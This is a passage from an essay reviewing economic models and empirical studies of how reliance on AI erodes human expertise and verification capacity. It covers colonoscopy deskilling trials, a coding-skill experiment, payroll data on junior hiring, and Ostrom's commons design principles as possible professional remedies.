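The twenty firms neglect training because most of the damage falls on others. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that an organization may let its skills decline even when it bears all the damage itself. The paper models one organization that looks for a particular kind of error, for example in changes to its software, using trained staff and an automated checker that sometimes fails.

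The organization has three sources of evidence about each piece of work: basic tests that need no special training, the skill of its staff, and the checker. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, the total evidence is

*E* = 0.25 + *K* + *C*,

where 0.25 comes from the basic tests, *K* is the staff's trained skill and *C* is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The share of errors detected is

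Φ(√*E* − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and 1.645 fixes false alarms at 5% of sound work.

Additional evidence helps less when detection is already high. By this formula, if staff have a skill of 2.46, one more unit of skill raises detection from 50% to 61% with no checker, from about 72% to 79% with a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), and only from 99.6% to 99.7% with a strong one (*C* = 16). A better checker therefore reduces what the organization gains from skilled staff on an ordinary day, so the case for training them depends more on the days when the checker is down.

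Skill also costs money to maintain. In the illustration, it fades by 15% each period unless the organization provides training or reserves some routine work for practice, and new skill starts to count in the next period. Outages are uncommon but long. A working checker has a 3% chance of being down in the next period, while an outage has an 88% chance of continuing. The organization chooses whatever minimizes the total cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. These are its choices after the checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when it then fails:

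| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization gives up routine practice entirely and keeps a little training. When that checker first fails, the organization's staff detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the training would. The organization starts rebuilding at once, so most of the shortfall in detection is gone within ten periods.

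Nobody in this model is careless or shortsighted. Averaged over working periods and outages, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. An organization that cares about the average is right to make this trade, but one that must be able to catch serious errors on any given day, such as a hospital, may not want to.

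### Minimum standards and training delays

Such an organization could adopt a detection floor, a minimum share of errors that its staff must be able to catch without the checker. A floor of 50% costs nothing extra with the two weaker checkers, because the organization already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, the floor adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%. In this example, the organization would still pay about a third less with the best checker and the floor (0.807) than with the intermediate checker (1.203).

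An organization can also cope with an outage by accepting more false alarms. If the organization with the best checker lets false alarms rise from 5% to 20% of sound work, its initial detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no added skill. A software team might tolerate that false alarm rate for a week, but a hospital would be recalling one in five healthy patients.

A promise to retrain people after a failure offers no protection until the training takes effect. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and must wait four periods for new training to count. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before new training counts. To still have a skill level of 1 in the fourth period, after three rounds of loss, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training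 takes *L* periods, an organization that needs *K* must start with *K* ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1).

Long training makes this reserve large. With the same 10% annual loss and a ten-year wait, the organization would have to start with about 2.6 times the expertise it needs (1 ÷ 0.9⁹). The figure would be lower if staff regained skill by working through the outage or if trainees were already on the way. Gan and Gan also count experienced recruits as new supply, and one hospital could fill a gap by hiring. But if ten hospitals use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, they cannot all hire one another's radiologists. A shared pool therefore needs its own reserve, and no single hospital can judge how large that should be from its own staffing plan.

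Gan and Gan do not model that pool, but they do consider an organization that bears only part of the harm it causes. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. The organization never invests in skill if its share of the harm is below 6.1% when outages strike independently in each period, or below 3.4% when they tend to persist. Each of the twenty firms bears 5% of the harm it causes, so by these figures it would never train anyone if outages were independent, but might train a little if they tended to persist.

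The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real workplace. The main result depends on how people and software combine. Gan and Gan assume that experts add independent information while the checker is working, so a better checker can partly replace them. They contrast this with a model by Simrita Singh, Naireet Ghosh and Tinglong Dai in which human skill matters only when AI fails. In that case, a more accurate checker would not by itself make skill less valuable. The main result can also fail if experts get more out of a good tool than novices do. In the illustration, it holds at any checker quality when false alarms exceed about 2.3%, and at stricter limits once the checker and basic tests alone catch at least half the errors.

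### Taxing the damage to others

An organization with a perfect detection floor would still have no reason to protect anyone else's expertise. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary paper from New York University, models a large population of workers who each decide how much thinking to hand over to AI. Unaided work and deliberate practice build their skill, which otherwise fades. Relying on AI builds up what Meng calls cognitive debt, which is work they produced with AI but could not reproduce or check themselves. The debt does no visible harm until the AI fails.

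Meng identifies three costs that workers impose on one another and ignore when they choose how much to use AI:

- Systemic risk. AI systems that share training data tend to fail together, so each person's reliance makes a general failure more likely and more damaging.
- Lost verification capacity. Skilled people correct errors in work that others use and train their successors, so everyone loses something when one person's skill fades.
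- An arms race. When some workers produce more with AI, employers expect more from everybody, which pushes the rest to rely on it too.

Meng proposes a tax on using AI as a substitute for thinking, equal to the sum of the three costs. The tax would rise when the AI market became more concentrated and during long quiet periods, when people become complacent and debt builds up.

The twenty-firm example shows why the size of such a tax matters. A firm that automates costs the other nineteen 12 each, or 228 altogether. A tax just above 88 would stop the firms in the example, but it would not stop a firm that saved 150 by automating, even though this would cost the group 240. A tax of 228 would stop that firm too, while a firm that saved 300 would pay the tax and automate. But to set the tax correctly, a government would have to know the damage in advance.

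It would also have to distinguish AI use that replaces thinking from use that teaches. Meng's test is whether a session leaves the person better able to do the task unaided, which is sensible but hard to apply using invoices. Meng also suggests professional examinations without AI and required deliberate practice. These resemble the minimum level of practice that Bainbridge's work implies, and would be easier for a licensing body to run.

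Some of Meng's conclusions follow directly from pessimistic assumptions. The model assumes that the debt compounds faster than skill fades. It also assumes that workers estimate the risk of failure from how often failures have happened, so each year without a failure makes them feel safer as the danger grows. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the risk builds up would not necessarily make this mistake. The arms-race part of the tax has a weaker basis than the rest, because in the model's equilibrium everyone meets the employers' benchmark, so nobody is penalized for falling short, and the equations for each worker's choice omit competitive pressure.

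### Can shared knowledge collapse?

Meng's workers lose their own skills, but a community can also stop producing the knowledge its members share. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) divide what a person needs for a good decision into general knowledge, such as how a disease progresses, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's history. Each makes the other more useful. When people study a case, they learn about it and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone can use. AI that gives good advice about the case reduces their reason to study, and when they don't study, that contribution is lost.

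Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, reduce this mechanism to a simple equation. If *G* is the stock of general knowledge, δ the share that becomes outdated each period, *e* people's average effort and λ the amount each unit of effort adds, then

next period's *G* = (1 − δ)*G* + λ*e*.

The stock of general knowledge settles where the loss δ*G* equals the gain λ*e*, so *G* = λ*e*/δ. If AI leads people to halve their effort, general knowledge eventually halves too. Having less general knowledge makes studying a case less rewarding, so people cut their effort again. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, this continues until no general knowledge remains and even excellent advice about the case is useless.

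They find that moderately accurate AI can therefore be better for society than very accurate AI. A summary from MIT's Stone Center, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes the remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives this kind of personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The moratorium would let knowledge recover past a tipping point, and the cap would keep people learning. In medicine, this would mean deliberately giving today's patients worse advice to preserve knowledge for later ones. Few doctors or regulators would accept that, and Kallel and El Louadi call the remedy politically infeasible.

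In the same model, better sharing of what people learn always makes them better off and makes collapse less likely. The Stone Center notes that where training is mandatory, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it, because people cannot cut their effort as sharply. A profession that requires training could therefore prevent collapse without making the software less accurate.

Nobody has yet measured how strongly effort responds to AI, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the prediction of collapse depends on it. They cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers may be sharing less of what they learn, or working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems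 and so add new general knowledge.

Hollis Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Acemoglu and colleagues model identical cohorts that each make a single choice about effort. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations and people with different preferences would change their conclusions about stability. Older people who keep and pass on what they know could well slow a collapse. But Ide's model includes overlapping generations, and the transmission of expertise can still deteriorate in it because automation changes who learns from whom.

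### The growing cost of checking

A profession that supervises AI may have more work to check at the same time as it loses expertise. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result can fall only so far, because checking takes human time. As the gap between these costs widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to verify.

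Catalini and colleagues describe two ways human verification erodes. The "Missing Junior Loop" is the loss of entry-level practice that Lovett describes. In the "Codifier's Curse," experts turn what they know into data that trains their own replacements. A senior radiologist might earn a good fee for labelling difficult scans, but each scan she labels makes her colleagues' judgement a little less scarce. Labelling uses the pool differently from hiring, so a rule that protected junior posts would not limit it.

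The same recorded expertise could also help train people. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to speed up learning by providing simulated practice, and a radiology simulator would need a library of expertly labelled scans. Whether codifying expertise depletes the pool or renews it may therefore depend on who gets access to the recordings, and a profession could set rules about that.

Firms gain from deploying AI whose work they cannot check, and spread the risk across everyone who relies on that work. Catalini and colleagues want governments to hold firms liable for that risk and to treat the infrastructure for verification as a public good. Their argument depends heavily on checking remaining a lot of work, and some checking already takes little, as when a computer verifies a formal mathematical proof. They reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both miss the same errors,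 but how often that happens will vary from task to task.

### Could firms enforce the rules themselves?

All these models help explain why sensible people might let expertise decline. They differ in whether anything is shared and in their proposed remedies.

| Model | What it covers | What can decline | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | One expert and one novice | The profit from training | AI that makes trained people much more productive |
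| Ide | An economy of experts and novices | Novices' access to the best experts | Technology that leads the best experts to take on more novices |
| Gan and Gan | One organization | Its own staff's ability to find errors | A detection floor, with regular tests and a reserve of skill |
| Meng | Many workers who share verification capacity | Unaided skill across the population | A tax on AI use, set by a social planner |
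| Acemoglu and colleagues | Communities that share knowledge | General knowledge | Better sharing, and limits on AI's accuracy |
| Catalini and colleagues | The whole economy | Human capacity to verify AI's work | Liability rules and public investment |

Self-governance plays no part in the main results of these models. The remedies come from better technology, a single organization's policy or a government, and nobody in the models monitors a neighbour or votes on a rule. Hardin treated his herdsmen in roughly the same way, and Ostrom's objection applies here too. The models can show that the incentives to neglect training are strong without showing that a profession would be unable to change them.

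Repeating the twenty-firm example suggests what self-governance could add. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, the losses arrive in the year that causes them, and each firm keeps training only while all the others do. A firm that automates gains 88 in the first year, but the others then stop training too, and it loses 140 in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, those losses are worth 1,400 today, so no firm gains by automating first, even without a fine of 220.

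The threat works only if the firms can see what the others are doing. If a firm could hide its automation for ten years, it would collect 88 a year, and at the same discount rate its gains would roughly cancel its later losses. Hiding may not be difficult if the firm keeps its juniors on the payroll, as Lovett pointed out. Retaliation also destroys the training that the firms wanted to protect. Even with perfect monitoring, an outcome in which every firm automates is just as stable, because a firm that expects the others to automate gains nothing by being the only one to train.

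## Clinical, experimental and payroll evidence on the loss of expertise

The economic models rest on the assumption that people lose skills they stop using and that juniors learn less when software does their work. If these effects are weak, a profession may have little loss of expertise to prevent. A pool of expertise could shrink because experienced people lose the ability to work unaided, novices never gain it, or employers hire fewer novices. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, and evidence on one supports few conclusions about the others.

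### Four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. Software can now detect suspicious spots in the video and mark them on the screen.

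Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

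The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

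The detection rate was 25.3% on days with the software and 22.4% without it. Before the doctors had any software, their rate was 28.4%, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if exposure to AI made doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy in the many trials where AI appeared to raise detection, some of its apparent benefit came from a weakened comparison group.

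All three rates could also be explained by patients in the later period having fewer adenomas. Doctors would then have found fewer with or without the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period. People who had been waiting may have had a lower risk than those the clinics had already seen. However, the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but they lacked the reason for referral for 37% of patients and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

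The study had no group of clinics that worked without AI throughout those months. Such a group would have helped to separate the software's effect from a change in patients.

The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors, and the men's change was small enough to be due to chance. Clinics that started with high rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it explains less convincingly why they fell at all four.

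It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods, about six per 100 colonoscopies. There were too few advanced adenomas to rule out a modest change in either direction.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

Three months seems too short for doctors to forget a skill they have practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

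If a doctor performs worse without the software, the cause matters little to the patient being examined but a lot to a profession deciding how to respond. A doctor whose attention has slipped may recover after a warning or a few weeks without AI, while one who has lost a skill needs to practise it again.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret its results more favourably, as skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills its staff need if the software is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether the doctors improved at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori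 describe their study as generating a hypothesis and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian one that reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 during the study.

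Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Three of the experienced doctors finished with lower rates than they started with, and three with higher rates.

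This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval of the odds ratio for detection after AI versus before runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so a lasting loss that large would be hard to reconcile with the Norwegian results. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The less experienced group also had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some damage from AI.

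Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm might therefore be temporary.

The Japanese evidence makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed software in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without it throughout. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and the same number without it, matching the patients for characteristics that might affect the result. Unaided detection did not decline. Among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was installed, it continued to improve,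 while those with lower initial rates showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomed this study's findings, notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the doctors were not beginners. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, answers that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that cancers averaging two centimetres across are hard to miss with or without software. He thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. But if sicker patients were examined without AI, that could also have made unaided detection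 look better than it was.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Unaided detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors before AI and on AI-free days after it arrived | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No clinics without AI, and a change in the flow of patients |
| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before AI and after its removal | No significant change | Few doctors, and a fixed order of periods |
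| Okumura and colleagues | Trends over three years in rooms with and without AI | No decline | One centre, with possible differences between patients |

None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. Together they make it plausible that experts detect less on days when the software is off, but they do not show that this usually happens or that it lasts. The Polish result has nevertheless received much more attention than the others. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news article first published in *Nature*, Lenharo (2026) presents it as evidence that deskilling has begun and does not mention the Norwegian or Japanese study.

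Longer reliance may do more damage. Lenharo also describes research that Tapani Rinta-Kahila published in 2018 on a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case shows that experienced people can forget how to do work they remain responsible for, but it doesn't show how often or how quickly this happens.

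The accountants had to remember procedures, whereas the Polish doctors still examined a bowel every working day. This difference may matter more than the kind of software they used. According to research that Gan and Gan cite, people lose unused cognitive skills faster than unused physical ones, and airline pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flight. So a profession should probably worry first about tasks that its members have stopped doing altogether.

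### What novices learn when AI writes the code

Novices have no existing skill to lose, so researchers have to compare what they learn with and without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in a randomized trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Both worked at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, so their unfavourable result ran against their employer's commercial interest.

The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. To complete two coding tasks, they had to learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program handle several tasks at once. None of them had used it before. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. All the participants then took a quiz on Trio, covering concepts, reading code and finding errors.

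The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when checking AI's work. The engineers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Engineers with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz than those without it, a gap of about a quarter of the other group's score. Some accounts wrongly describe this as 17% lower. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, gives the effect size as 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer with AI would have scored below about 77% of those without it. But with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

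Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who left it to generate the code scored below 40%. This suggests that juniors in training should be allowed to ask AI for explanations but should have to write the code themselves. The trial supports that rule less firmly than it supports the overall difference, because Shen and Tamkin randomized who got the assistant but not how the engineers used it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with, and might have done well anyway. A better test would randomly assign some people to an assistant that only explains and others to one that also writes code.

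The trial shows that AI can reduce how much people learn about a new tool in one sitting. It cannot show whether they would catch up over the next month, or whether five years of working this way would make someone a worse engineer. An engineer who later had to repair the code might learn what she missed the first time, but if she also gave the repair to AI, she might never learn it.

Other training evidence is more encouraging. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse after losing it than they had at the start. Okumura's reply to Henry and East cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues that linked detection software in doctors' initial training to better colonoscopies later. The study was retrospective, so its groups of trainees may have differed in other ways. A beginner using detection software still has to steer the camera, look at the spot the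 software marks and decide whether it is a polyp, which gives her a chance to learn from its suggestions. An engineer using a coding assistant can accept a finished program without understanding it.

Asking people to engage with an AI's reasoning can improve their judgement while they use it, as in the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues that Lovett cites. Access alone may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. These trials measured how well people work with AI available, so they don't show whether a doctor who follows a good workflow for years will learn enough to work without it. A trial could measure this by adding a later test with the AI switched off.

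People can also learn outside routine work. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. It is less clear that simulators can reproduce the range of cases that juniors meet in ordinary work.

### Fewer beginners

Even if AI harmed no one's learning, a profession would shrink if employers stopped hiring beginners. Payroll records are a good source on this because they show month by month how many people of each age work in each occupation. Lovett claims that early-career employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. He relies largely on American research, including a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and also cites studies of British and German labour markets.

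Economists usually compare young workers in occupations that AI could change a great deal with young workers in other occupations, or with older workers in the same occupations. A recession that affected all these groups equally would not create a gap between them, but anything besides AI that particularly affected beginners in the exposed occupations would. Remote work is a plausible example. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home. If employers find it hard to teach beginners over video calls, they may prefer experienced recruits whether or not AI can do the junior work.

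The two explanations imply different hiring patterns. If remote work is responsible, hiring of beginners should have weakened most in occupations that moved out of the office, including those where AI is of little use. If AI is responsible, hiring should have weakened in occupations exposed to AI even where everyone still works in the office, and mainly after employers adopted the tools. Both could be responsible. The cause matters less for the pool of expertise than for AI policy, because a profession that trains too few people will run short of experts either way. But the remedy would depend on the cause, since a rule about automation would do little for juniors whose problem was that their supervisors worked from home.

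Readers can also easily mistake a gap in employment between occupations for the number of jobs lost. In an invented example, an exposed occupation and an unexposed one each employ 1,000 beginners. Two years later, the exposed occupation employs 900 and the unexposed one employs 1,080. The exposed occupation now employs about 17% fewer beginners than the other, but it has lost only 10% of its own. The 10% loss is the relevant figure for how many people are learning the work.

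Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours, which is evidence against a general collapse in demand for workers. Junior hiring could still have fallen, because an average across all workers can stay level while a few beginners lose out, and people who never got a job have no earnings at that job to decline. The effect may also differ between Denmark and the United States, because American employers can usually dismiss and replace staff more easily than European ones.

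Another limit of payroll records is that they track jobs better than careers. A graduate who cannot find a junior software job this year might find one next year, learn the trade at a smaller firm, or become a teacher. In the first two cases the profession still gains an expert, perhaps a little late. Researchers could distinguish a delay from a loss by following graduates for five or ten years, but generative AI has not been widely used for long enough for the later years of that data to exist.

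A fall in hiring also takes years to reduce the number of experts. In a hypothetical profession with 10,000 experts, 250 retire each year and 250 beginners finish ten years of training. If employers permanently cut the intake of beginners by 20%, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because the people who qualify in that time have already started training. After that, the profession loses 50 experts a year. It still has 9,500 twenty years after the cut, and if experts work for 40 years after qualifying, the number eventually settles at 8,000. A count of experts in the first decade would show no decline, even though one would be certain to follow unless employers hired more beginners or experts retired later.

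### Measuring a whole profession

No published study appears to have measured the depletion of a whole profession's expertise. Payroll studies count workers but do not test their skills. The colonoscopy studies test skills, but in a few dozen doctors at most, and a trial of 52 engineers lasted only one session, too short to show how expertise changes over a career. These results cannot be combined to fill the gap because they come from different occupations, such as the fall in junior hiring among programmers and the fall in detection among Polish doctors.

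Workers' worry about losing skills and their confidence in using AI would both be misleading indicators of lost expertise. In a survey of American health workers that Lenharo reports, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The concern is common, but workers who worry may be guarding against the danger, and those who don't may have failed to notice it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a proposal by the Danish researchers Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner for organizations to track human as well as technical capacity, including employees' confidence in using AI. Managers may find that confidence useful to track, but it is not evidence that employees can do the work competently without AI.

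Results that people achieve with AI can be just as misleading about their own skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The higher detection rate is very good for patients, but it does not show whether radiologists' unaided skill changed as they read less. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

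Total headcount can also hide a shortage of senior people. Gan and Gan use records from ICLR, a large AI research conference where reviewers assess each paper and more senior area chairs weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference introduced a reviewing requirement, but the number of area chairs grew by only 32%, so each chair's load rose from fewer than 12 papers to about 14.

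A profession that wanted to know the state of its pool would need several measures, including some of supervision as well as skill.

| Measure | What a decline or rise would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who start supervised work each year | A future shortage, years before it arrives | Juniors who are present but learn little |
| Cases that juniors complete without AI | Loss of practice | Whether the practice teaches them anything |
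| Trainees and checking work per supervisor | Overuse of senior staff's time | The quality of the supervision |
| Errors that people catch on a test without AI | Loss of unaided skill | Whether they pay the same attention at work |
| Time that a lapsed practitioner needs to recover | The size of the reserve that the field should keep | Sudden changes in the kinds of error |

The test without AI is the most important of these and the one that professions are least likely to have. To get informative results, a professional body would have to test a random sample of its members, since those confident of their skill are more likely to volunteer. It would give them cases whose correct answers are known from later evidence, and plant errors of the kind that AI makes. It would repeat the test every few years and compare people at the same career stage, such as radiologists tested in 2026 and in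 2032, each five years after qualifying. Comparing today's juniors with today's seniors would not show whether expertise had declined, because juniors have always known less.

Such a test would not need a very large sample. Suppose radiologists catch 75% of planted errors on average, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Testing about 120 radiologists from each cohort would then give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average to 70%. A profession would need a larger sample to compare regions or specialties, and it would have to keep the cases secret so that nobody could train for them.

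Cohort tests could show that skill had declined, but not why. Medical schools might have changed their teaching, or the most able students might have chosen other careers. Gan and Gan propose following the same people over time, recording the work they do by hand and repeatedly testing which errors they can detect unaided. Budzyń and colleagues want randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI, in random order. A profession could combine these by testing everyone in the sample and randomly giving some of them protected time to work without AI. If their scores stayed steady while the others' fell, that would be good evidence that reliance on AI caused the decline and that practice was a remedy.

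Measuring baseline skill is urgent because, while a profession can recover its payroll records years later, it can't go back and test how well its members read scans in 2026.

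## Field studies and laboratory experiments on commons rules

If a profession tested its members and found their skills declining, it would still have to decide how to respond. Ostrom's principles are one possible guide, and researchers have compared them with the record of many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Economists have also run laboratory experiments in which volunteers share an artificial resource and the experimenters can change one rule at a time.

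### Support for the principles in 77 cases

The best-known review, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), covers 91 studies that evaluated Ostrom's design principles, some without mentioning her list. Two people scored each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5 and used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive." Nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged 2.33, so most of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork.

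Cox and colleagues then examined 77 cases. For each, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether it met each principle. They left a principle blank if the original author gave no information on it, so the evidence on any one principle comes from 22 to 63 cases.

Cox and colleagues also split three of the principles in two, because each contained two requirements that a community could meet separately. For example, villagers may know who belongs to their group without agreeing where its forest ends. Their rules may suit the local rainfall but allocate water without regard to who cleans the canal. They may have guards who answer to a distant ministry instead of to the villagers. The success rates below are calculated from the counts they published.

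| Principle | Success rate where present | Success rate where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear membership | 79% of 39 cases | 8% of 24 |
| 1B. Clear limits to the resource | 71% of 31 | 36% of 11 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 80% of 25 | 0% of 5 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 92% of 12 | 10% of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 74% of 27 | 27% of 22 |
| 4A. Monitors exist | 76% of 42 | 14% of 21 |
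| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 96% of 28 | 20% of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 65% of 20 | 25% of 16 |
| 6. Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 76% of 34 | 25% of 8 |
| 7. Recognized right to organize | 68% of 41 | 30% of 10 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 68% of 40 | 36% of 11 |

Every difference is in the direction Ostrom predicted, and all but the one for nested enterprises are statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the largest differences are for proportionality and accountable monitoring. For the hospitals, proportionality would mean that a hospital that employs many radiologists also trains many, or pays others to train them. Clear membership, which licensed professions already have, is also associated with success, but eight of the 39 communities that had it still failed.

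In their revised list of principles, Cox and colleagues divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource. They cite a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, in which the two that assessed their oyster stocks appeared more sustainable. A profession would need both kinds of monitoring. Radiology, for example, would need to inspect hospitals' training records to learn which hospitals had stopped training radiologists, and to test radiologists to learn whether they could read a scan unaided.

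### The cases nobody wrote up

Selection bias can make a collection of case studies show an association that doesn't exist, if the cases researchers publish differ from the ones they don't. In a hypothetical set of 100 commons, half have a rule that makes no difference, and half the commons succeed both with and without it. Fifty cases then fit the theory that the rule helps (rule and success, or no rule and failure) and 50 do not. If researchers write up 80% of the cases that fit and 40% of those that don't, the published record will contain 40 supportive cases and 20 unsupportive ones.

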